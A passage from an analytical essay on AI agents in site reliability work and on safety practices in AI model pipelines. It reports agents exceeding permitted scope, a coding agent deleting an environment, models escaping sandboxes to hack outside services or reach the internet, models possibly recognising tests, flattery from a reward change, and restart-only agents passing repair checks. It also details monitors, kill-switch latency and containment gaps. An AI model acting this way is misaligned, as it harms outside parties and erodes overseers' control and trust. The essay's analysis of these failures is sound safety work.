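With T = 52, p = 0.82 and t = 5, that comes to 14.4 minutes. By the same formula, the agent would save time even if it were right only one time in eight, as long as engineers always recognised a wrong answer within five minutes. A persuasive wrong answer could delay them by far more than that.

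Most of KRCA's mistakes occurred when an important service lacked telemetry or when several cascading failures happened at once. Hyperscale operators' worst outages often involve one or both, so the 82% may not hold for those outages. KRCA also leaves the repair to engineers.

### Diagnosis benchmarks

Benchmarks allow fairer comparisons between models because every model gets the same incidents. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 gigabytes of recorded telemetry. The best agent at the benchmark's release fully solved 11.34% of the failures. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 34.9%, according to LLM Stats.

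When Jha and colleagues introduced *ITBench*, another early benchmark, agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability incidents. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) turned part of *ITBench* into 59 diagnosis tasks based on recorded incidents. An agent has to list the parts of the system that caused the failure. It scores nothing if it misses any of them, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. If an incident has two causes, an agent that lists both, plus two parts that didn't cause the failure, scores 50%.

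Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May 2026 with 47%. In late November the top score was 56.2%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are not the share of incidents solved, so they are not directly comparable with the 11.4%. Longer investigations did not give better answers in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%.

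Models do much better when they only have to identify which recent change caused a failure. Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* tests this in 36 scenarios by giving them the failing system and a list of recent changes. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got every scenario right in October 2026. This is a small test from a company that sells monitoring software, but the skill is useful because an engineer who knows which change caused a failure can often just undo it. It would not have helped much with the Microsoft 365 outage, where the harmful change was more than three months old.

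The method with the highest average score also may not be the best one for an operator's own system. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems, because engineers often treat a high average as a recommendation for their own system.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Most of these scores count an answer as correct if it names the right part of the system. If the database causes 60% of a company's outages, a program that always names the database is right 60% of the time without examining anything. Engineers cannot tell from its answer whether the database caused the outage they are dealing with.

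*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang et al., 2026) argues that labelling only the root cause largely reduces the task to pattern matching, so it labels the whole path from the fault to the symptom. *DataTrace* (2026), a related benchmark for data systems, reports that *OpenRCA 2.0* found many correct answers without proper support. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) similarly gives each of its 754 cases a graph of the evidence that an agent should collect. The reported accuracy is 76%, but agents had the complete evidence only 38% of the time. If both figures cover the same cases, at least half of the correct answers rested on incomplete evidence.

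The right repair for a faulty service depends on what is wrong with it. Restarting a payments service relieves a memory leak for a while but does not correct a wrong timeout setting. An agent that has correctly guessed which service is faulty may therefore still choose the wrong repair.

Agents often settle on a cause too early. The agent supplied with OpenRCA tends to choose the first anomaly it detects, and often leaves some of the files unread. *EviRCA* (2026) cites research suggesting that weak and strong models share most of their failures because of how engineers build the agents. Its remedy is to have ordinary software extract the evidence, so that the language model only has to reason about it. KRCA's results partly support this, but also show a real difference between models.

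### From diagnosis to repair

Benchmarks that let agents change a running system need a different definition of success. AIOpsLab has 86 scenarios for detecting, locating, explaining or repairing a fault, but only 13 involve repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49 of the 86, according to *AOI* (2026). In the original ITBench, a program that only kept restarting servers could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks, because restarting cleared the alert even though it didn't fix the defect.

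In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that flaw and check the state of the live system instead of the alert. Their 90 live problems include hardware faults and unrelated minor disturbances. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, correctly diagnosing and repairing 60.7% of the problems, or 53.7% when the disturbances were present.

Agents repaired 68% to 89% of the problems they diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they misdiagnosed. The gap overstates the value of a correct diagnosis, because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Like human engineers, agents can often restore service without knowing the cause. They did so by matching a symptom to a repair that usually works, or by trying repairs until the failure ended.

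Agents did worst at understanding interactions. One SREGym problem creates a metastable failure in a hotel-booking application with a 50-millisecond timeout and up to 30 retries. By the formula from the database example, a service with that many retries becomes vulnerable at about 3% of its capacity. A brief shortage of processor time then starts the collapse. Traces and settings reveal the application's part in such failures, and agents usually found it, but none connected it with the system's limited resources. Clark and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

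*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 20 repair tasks. An agent has an hour to repair a live application, such as an online shop, while simulated users keep sending requests. When the agent finishes, a program measures errors, delays and goodput for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or repeats the trigger to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent has not damaged data or changed anything outside its permitted scope.

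GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, averaged over their reasoning settings. The best configuration passed 64.3%. For the eight models with five settings, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest but raised the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agents usually made their first correct change within a few minutes. In 1,638 attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of these attempts still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining or duplicate records remained. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, sometimes because it kept adjusting a setting it had already fixed. Across all 3,000 attempts, 15% included a change the task did not permit.

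The tasks cover only three applications, so the scores may not hold elsewhere. The scores also don't show how agents compare with people. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark called DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

### Agents with permission to change live systems

Companies already sell agents for this work, including AWS DevOps Agent, Azure SRE Agent and Devin Oncall. Devin Oncall's maker says it answers alerts first and calls a person when necessary. Google requires a person to approve its own agent's riskier repairs. There is little public data on how often agents' actions in live systems help or do harm.

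In the best-known report of harm, the Financial Times said in early 2026 that a 13-hour AWS interruption in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption mainly affected China.

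Amazon denied that AI caused the outage. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson calls it a brief event and attributes it to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. In the Financial Times article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. They also described another incident involving AI tools, which Amazon said had not affected any customer-facing AWS service.

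Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* counters that an AI agent did make this error, even though a person could have.

Both explanations can be true. Loose permissions allowed the deletion, and if the sources are right, the agent chose it. Naming only the permissions is incomplete in the same way as naming a single root cause in a postmortem. Whether the AI mattered depends on how often an engineer with the same task and permissions would have deleted the environment, and neither side offers evidence on this. In a test that Fu and colleagues cite, coding agents with incomplete instructions exceeded their authority in 56% to 68% of runs. This suggests that giving an agent all of its user's permissions is risky, even if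 the user has never misused them. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so a full postmortem would be better evidence than either account.

### Restored understanding or another opaque system

One view is that these tools restore some of the understanding people have lost, because an agent can examine more telemetry in minutes than an engineer can in hours. KRCA's record supports this view for finding a faulty service among thousands, and Edge Delta's results support it for finding a harmful recent change.

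The opposing view is that an agent is one more system that nobody fully understands. Jiang and colleagues found that a malformed reply from a single tool could seriously mislead the whole group of agents. An agent can also fail along with the system it is meant to repair. During Roblox's 2021 outage, a diagnosis agent would have lacked the same measurements that the engineers lacked. If an agent can act on the system, its mistakes can also cause outages.

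The evidence favours the optimists on familiar faults in well-monitored systems and the sceptics on unfamiliar interactions. KRCA failed on cases with missing telemetry or simultaneous failures, and the agents in SREGym could not fully explain a metastable failure. For now, agents seem to help least with unfamiliar interactions, which are also the ones engineers have the most trouble understanding.

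An operator can test which view fits its own system. It could show the agent's report to engineers in a random half of incidents and compare how long users are affected, since a faster diagnosis doesn't help users if the fix comes no sooner. It should also check the agent's answers against later investigations, separately for familiar and new faults. Atlassian's record of accepted hypotheses is a start, but engineers may accept a plausible answer that is wrong.

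For agents that act, *SRE-Marathon* (2026) proposes a measure of risk:

risk = (actions outside the incident's scope + forbidden actions) / (executed actions + forbidden actions)

If an agent carries out 40 actions, three of them outside the incident's scope, and attempts two more that the rules forbid, its risk is 5/42, or about 12%. A needless restart and a deleted database count equally in this measure, so operators also need to record how much harm each action did, including any incidents the agent started or prolonged.

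Operators can run drills with the agent switched off. If engineers take much longer to find faults in these drills than they did before they had the agent, they may be losing skill even while the company's average repair time improves.

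## The same practices applied to building and releasing AI models

The agents that diagnose outages mostly work on systems that people built. In an AI-built pipeline, AI also helps produce the next model. Companies that train models have adopted many of the cloud operators' practices, and some have described publicly what happened when those practices failed.

### The stages of a pipeline

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A company produces and releases a model in roughly five stages:

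1. Data: engineers collect and filter text, and prepare tasks and example answers.
2. Training code: they write the programs that adjust the weights, and choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes them.
3. Training run: the model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
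4. Evaluation: engineers test what the model can do and how it behaves.
5. Release: people start to use the model, usually in steps.

OpenAI has described using AI in all five. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people or existing models write the example answers. One of OpenAI's internal models devised PowerCool, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate. OpenAI says it significantly improved results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public test of how few steps it takes to train a small language model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that AI monitors examine what the model does during training runs. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work". A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the barriers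 around its training systems. After release, AI agents help staff look for misuse.

These examples don't show what share of the work AI does. PowerCool came from a test on a small model, so it is weak evidence about who designs OpenAI's largest runs. People also still decide whether to release a model. Based on these statements, OpenAI's pipeline is only partly AI-built.

### Counterparts of the cloud practices

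| Cloud practice | Counterpart for AI models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Training metrics, evaluation scores, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | A bad answer produces no error code |
| Canary | Trial with a small share of users, use by staff, access for vetted outsiders | Users may like a harmful change |
| Configuration change | New system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) | The learned behaviour stays in the weights |
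| Rollback | Restoring an earlier saved model | Every later improvement goes too |
| Invariant | Test that a model must pass before release | Passing may depend on somebody's judgement |
| Cells | Sandbox, a closed environment with limited access | The model may look for a way out |
| Disaster drill | Other models' attempts to break out of the sandbox | A stronger model may find a route they missed |
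| Postmortem | Public incident review | The cause may lie in training that nobody can retrace step by step |

A program can check an invariant such as "no confirmed payment is lost". Release rules for AI models are less exact. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capability, the same rule applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

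Some practices have no counterpart. Engineers can often remove one faulty change from ordinary software and keep the rest. Training combines the effects of all changes in the same weights, so removing one generally means training the model again without it. An error budget for answer quality would also be hard to set, because people would have to agree on what flattery is before they could count flattering answers the way cloud operators count failed requests.

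### Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had got worse. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In its postmortem, Anthropic traced the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

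According to Anthropic's status notice, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later added an older model, Opus 3, to the second problem in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). By 12 September the company had mitigated every cause it had found, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

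Anthropic lacked a reliable measure of the quality of the answers users were getting. As in a gray failure, a server can look healthy while promptly returning worse answers. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally.

An evaluation can miss a fault like this. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone can move its score by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A bug that affects 1% of requests and spoils half of the answers that would have been correct lowers the score by only 0.4 points. Detecting that drop takes about 108,000 answers, with the same error rates as in the canary example. The test questions also have to reach the faulty servers. InfoQ notes that Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so a good score on one might be weak evidence that the other two work correctly.

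Once engineers had found the faults, they were fairly simple to fix, because the infrastructure could be repaired without retraining a model. But the first bug had been active for a month by then, and the repair did not correct any broken code that users had already copied from Claude.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

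OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial, so the company combined them. It initially thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

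A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the rating signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

honest = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering = 0.5 + 0.4w

At w = 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At w = 0.45 those scores are reversed, so training favours flattery. The two answers score equally at w = 0.375. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly can pass their own tests but together cross that point.

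The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was a canary release with the wrong measure of harm. Flattery can raise approval, so the defect could look like an improvement in the trial, and a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The canary formula doesn't help here, since the trial probably produced plenty of sycophantic answers, but a test that scored those answers as failures would have helped.

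The harm could reach anyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. The rollback worked but could not undo the advice people had already received, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

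The company said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but afterwards concluded that no launch is "small".

### OpenAI's pauses and halt system, 2026

The harm in both 2025 cases came from models that companies had already released, but in July 2026 it came from models inside a laboratory. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, a research model, so a staged release could not have limited the damage.

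The signal was missing partly because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service that the models were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The order of events suggests that an ordinary service failure helped to expose the intrusion.

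In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring. Detectors that need little computing now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that need more. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Google limited the overhead of tracing by sampling requests, but a sample could easily miss a single attempt to break out.

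The new system soon faced a real incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the August rule called for a pause two hours earlier. The alert came in good time, but the connection between it and the automatic stop was missing.

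OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

The company also abandoned the model involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that OpenAI planned a fresh run with additional alignment work, which is training to make a model behave as its developers intend. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would normally take less computing, but engineers would need to know which checkpoint came before the problem, and a tendency to get around restrictions may develop gradually. When cloud operators restore an earlier version of their software, they usually know how it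 behaved in use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the resulting system. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Its strongest models continually try to get past the containment.

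The early stages of a model's rollout are not always the safest. A cloud canary usually has the same access as the software it replaces but serves fewer people. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, so it could do a great deal of damage even though few people are using it. OpenAI therefore tests the model before this stage, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves.

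OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops research jobs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitor detects a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The job can continue only by asking the model for more output.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

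The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove that delay. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program because the check happens where the model runs.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. If an alert again took 12 minutes and triggered the stop automatically, the agent would be online for almost 13 minutes, or longer if a person had to decide first. Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents are running, and OpenAI has used 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the stop took effect, compared with nine million in two and a half hours. Stopping them would not undo anything they had already done to outside systems.

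Control Room also fails in the opposite way to a system with static stability, which would keep running. If Control Room breaks, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose permission to run. This is reasonable for research, where a false stop wastes time and computing but doesn't cut off customers. Public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across many data centres designed to have no single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them.

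### Public reports on model behaviour

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a regular process for investigating and publishing cases in which models behave in unintended ways. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process in which any employee can propose a case for publication and the safety advisory group settles disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, so the process can cover near misses that would never appear in a cloud company's list of outages.

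The company still controls most of what outsiders learn. The July incident was an exception because two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. Most cloud postmortems have no independent counterpart.

Disclosure has been uneven. OpenAI published its report on the 20 September incident five days later. TechSpot describes another case, in which an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Until then, the portal's owners could not investigate or repair the weakness because they didn't know an agent had used it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

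## The argument for running AI-built pipelines this way, premise by premise

The owner of an AI-built pipeline could defend running it as cloud companies run their systems. On this argument, nobody has to understand a system in full as long as six conditions hold:

1. harm shows soon in signals that somebody watches;
2. each change can do only bounded damage;
3. the owner can restore the earlier state;
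4. a part behaves the same whether or not anybody is testing it;
5. somebody can come to understand any part in the time available;
6. changes arrive no faster than people or tools can check them.

Cloud operators roughly meet these conditions, the argument continues, and AI-built pipelines can meet them too.

Both the list and the claim that the six conditions are enough are reconstructed from operators' practices, but others have argued for several of the underlying ideas. Google's engineers argue for budgeting a tolerable amount of failure, Mace argues for ending an outage before understanding it, and Hochstein argues that partial knowledge of complex technology is normal. Wardley, by contrast, worries that nobody will understand code that nobody has studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume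 of AI-written work is overwhelming people's ability to understand and review it, which would break the last two conditions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

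### Early signs of harm

A flaw introduced in training can resemble either a crash or slow data corruption. GPT-4o's flattery was closer to a crash, since it affected ordinary conversations and OpenAI could see it within about three days. A model that writes slightly worse research code, or misbehaves only in rare situations, is more like a disk that changes a few records a day without setting off an alarm. If an operator keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the corruption after 60, every backup contains it. Every saved version of a model can likewise contain the same flaw, and a flawed model may also have written data or code for its successors.

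Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes harm that stayed hidden for months. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One break-in happened in January 2026, but nobody looked at the evidence until August, when Anthropic found it. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access.

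Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searches like this are the best reply to the worry about slow harm, because a complete record lets an owner go back and check for problems nobody had thought to look for. No human team could read that much, but the result depends on Claude reliably recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

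The detectors can also have gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. Pipeline owners can reasonably expect to notice frequent, obvious flaws quickly, but not rare or subtle ones.

### Limits on damage

A pipeline has some natural boundaries. A model in training needs little access to the outside world, and a company can release a finished model to a few users first. But these boundaries have to work. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so one company's mistakes could make the boundary fail repeatedly.

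A faulty change to training data or code may also affect every model a company later trains with it, and releasing those models gradually does not remove the fault. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may go undetected and are expensive to repair.

Supporters can answer that networks and permissions are ordinary engineering, which people know how to check. An owner can block all outside connections by default, use two barriers that share no settings, and stop AI systems from changing the tests that their successors must pass. Bounding the damage from a model's direct actions is therefore a realistic aim. Bounding the effect of a flaw that later models inherit is much harder.

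### Restoring a model and undoing its actions

Restoring an earlier version of a model is easier than many cloud rollbacks. The weights are files, so a company that has kept them can restore that version exactly, if it knows which version was sound.

Undoing a model's actions is a separate problem from replacing the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Going back to an older model would not have reversed any of those actions, and a company can't recall model weights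 that the public has downloaded.

An owner can make more actions reversible by holding outgoing emails for an hour and having agents work on copies of data, and can require a person's approval for the rest. Each measure slows the pipeline, and some actions will still be irreversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments that the company is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from reversible threats and from irreversible ones. This separation is sensible because a good record of undoing mistakes doesn't show how well a company handles irreversible ones.

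### Behaviour during tests

Tests of servers can mislead, as Microsoft found after testing its gateway update on the wrong hardware, but engineers can correct that by making the test more like live use. Unlike ordinary servers, some AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they recognised the tests or because their training had improved.

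If a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, more tests of the same kind will not help. A canary release likewise misses a defect if it never meets the condition that triggers the defect.

An owner can respond by monitoring live work as closely as tests, and by relying on barriers that hold whether or not the model treats the work as a test. Both are useful, but with live monitoring the first sign of a problem may be real harm. Cloud operators' experience supports this condition the least of the six.

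### Understanding a part when needed

AI could make this condition easier to meet. An engineer who has never seen a piece of code can ask a model to explain it, trace its dependencies and find the relevant tests. For old software whose authors have left, this may take minutes instead of days.

Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of output is a more immediate problem than its difficulty. They quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. These are individual remarks, but they come from people who work at the companies concerned.

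They propose comprehension audits, which work rather like a thesis defence:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes.
3. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Between them, they have to explain the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and show that they examined the results with care.
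4. If they fail, releases that depend on the work stop until they have repaired the gap in their understanding.

The number of random audits needed is calculated the same way as for a canary. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90. Audits are therefore good at finding a widespread loss of understanding, but a few of them can easily miss one dangerous component. They also don't cover the inside of the model, because the people responsible need only understand deep learning as well as the rest of the industry does. Bodkin and colleagues' evidence concerns declining human review in open-source AI projects, so it doesn't show how well the audits would work.

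AI explanations can partly replace an engineer who knows the component. They are good for locating code and describing what it does, and an engineer can check those claims. They are less reliable about why the code was written that way, because there may be no record of the reason. A model that misread the requirements when it wrote the code may repeat the mistake when it explains the code. An owner could test an explanation by asking the AI to predict the effect of disabling a component, then disabling it in a safe environment. If the predictions keep failing, the owner no longer understands the pipeline, even if the explanations are easy to follow. The owner also needs engineers skilled enough to judge the result, and they may lose that skill as AI does more of their work.

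### The rate of change

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that checking can keep up. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

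Human review did not keep up, however. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The rate of reversals stayed flat, which suggests automated review prevented a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a decline in quality, because their measures miss incidents, hard-to-maintain code and undiscovered defects. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage, for example, ran for more than three months before it did any harm.

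A constant failure rate can become too high as the number of changes grows. Suppose one change in 5,000 causes a ten-minute outage. At 10,000 changes a year, a service is down for 20 minutes. At 31,000, it is down for 62 minutes, which is more than a 99.99% availability target allows. To stay within that target, the owner has to make each change safer or limit its effects more tightly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring about the rate of change, since users receive new versions much less often than the growth in coding would suggest. But if activity rises by 180% and releases by 30%, each release contains about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Larger releases are harder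 to check, and when one fails, engineers have more changes to search through. The gap could also mean that much of the additional code has little use.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers surveyed reported receiving more pull requests because of AI, including low-effort ones from newcomers. Together these studies suggest that companies can produce and release more code without an immediate rise in visible failures. They do not show that AI can safely change a training pipeline at the same rate, because a fault there may take much longer to appear than one in a web service.

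### The outages of 12–17 November 2026

AI can also increase the rate of change by finding security flaws that people then have to fix. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, nine organisations had outages that made the news. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told members of Congress that hurried repairs of flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. The claim comes from three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun, and Stanciuc's publication had not verified it.

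Companies are under pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, also linked the outages to patching "on much larger scale". A week later Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, blamed AI-related security patching for recent problems at banks, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

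Hochstein compared the claim with what the press had reported about each incident. Only the NSA outage was explicitly reported as involving such patching. Its classified network slowed down after a patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Three others had different reported causes:

- Microsoft traced its outage to the July defect.
- Workday's recovery site wrote to live databases.
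- The Federal Aviation Administration suspected a new router in Arkansas, although Grossman (2026), in *The other side of scale*, notes that the router's manufacturer disputes this.

Apple blamed an internal update for its outage but didn't state the update's purpose. Too little is public about the other four outages to tell whether a security patch was involved.

Grossman considers a coincidence more likely than a common cause, and Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, also sees no sign of a connection. Whether coincidence is plausible depends on how often such outages normally happen, which nobody in this dispute states. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of five every six days, nine or more would occur in about 7% of six-day periods, or about four times a year. At an average of three, that would happen about once every four years. Reporters may also have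 covered smaller failures, such as Marriott's sign-in problems, because of the larger ones earlier.

The public evidence therefore supports the claim made to Congress for one of the nine outages. Bankers may know more about their failures than they have published, but they also have a reason to prefer the explanation that they were fixing security flaws. The NSA case still shows that a security patch can disrupt the system it is meant to protect, and AI has increased the number of patches.

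### Safeguards or limited capability

A good safety record supports the argument only if the safeguards produced it. An owner could have the same record because its models were not yet capable of serious harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this question in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. In that report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

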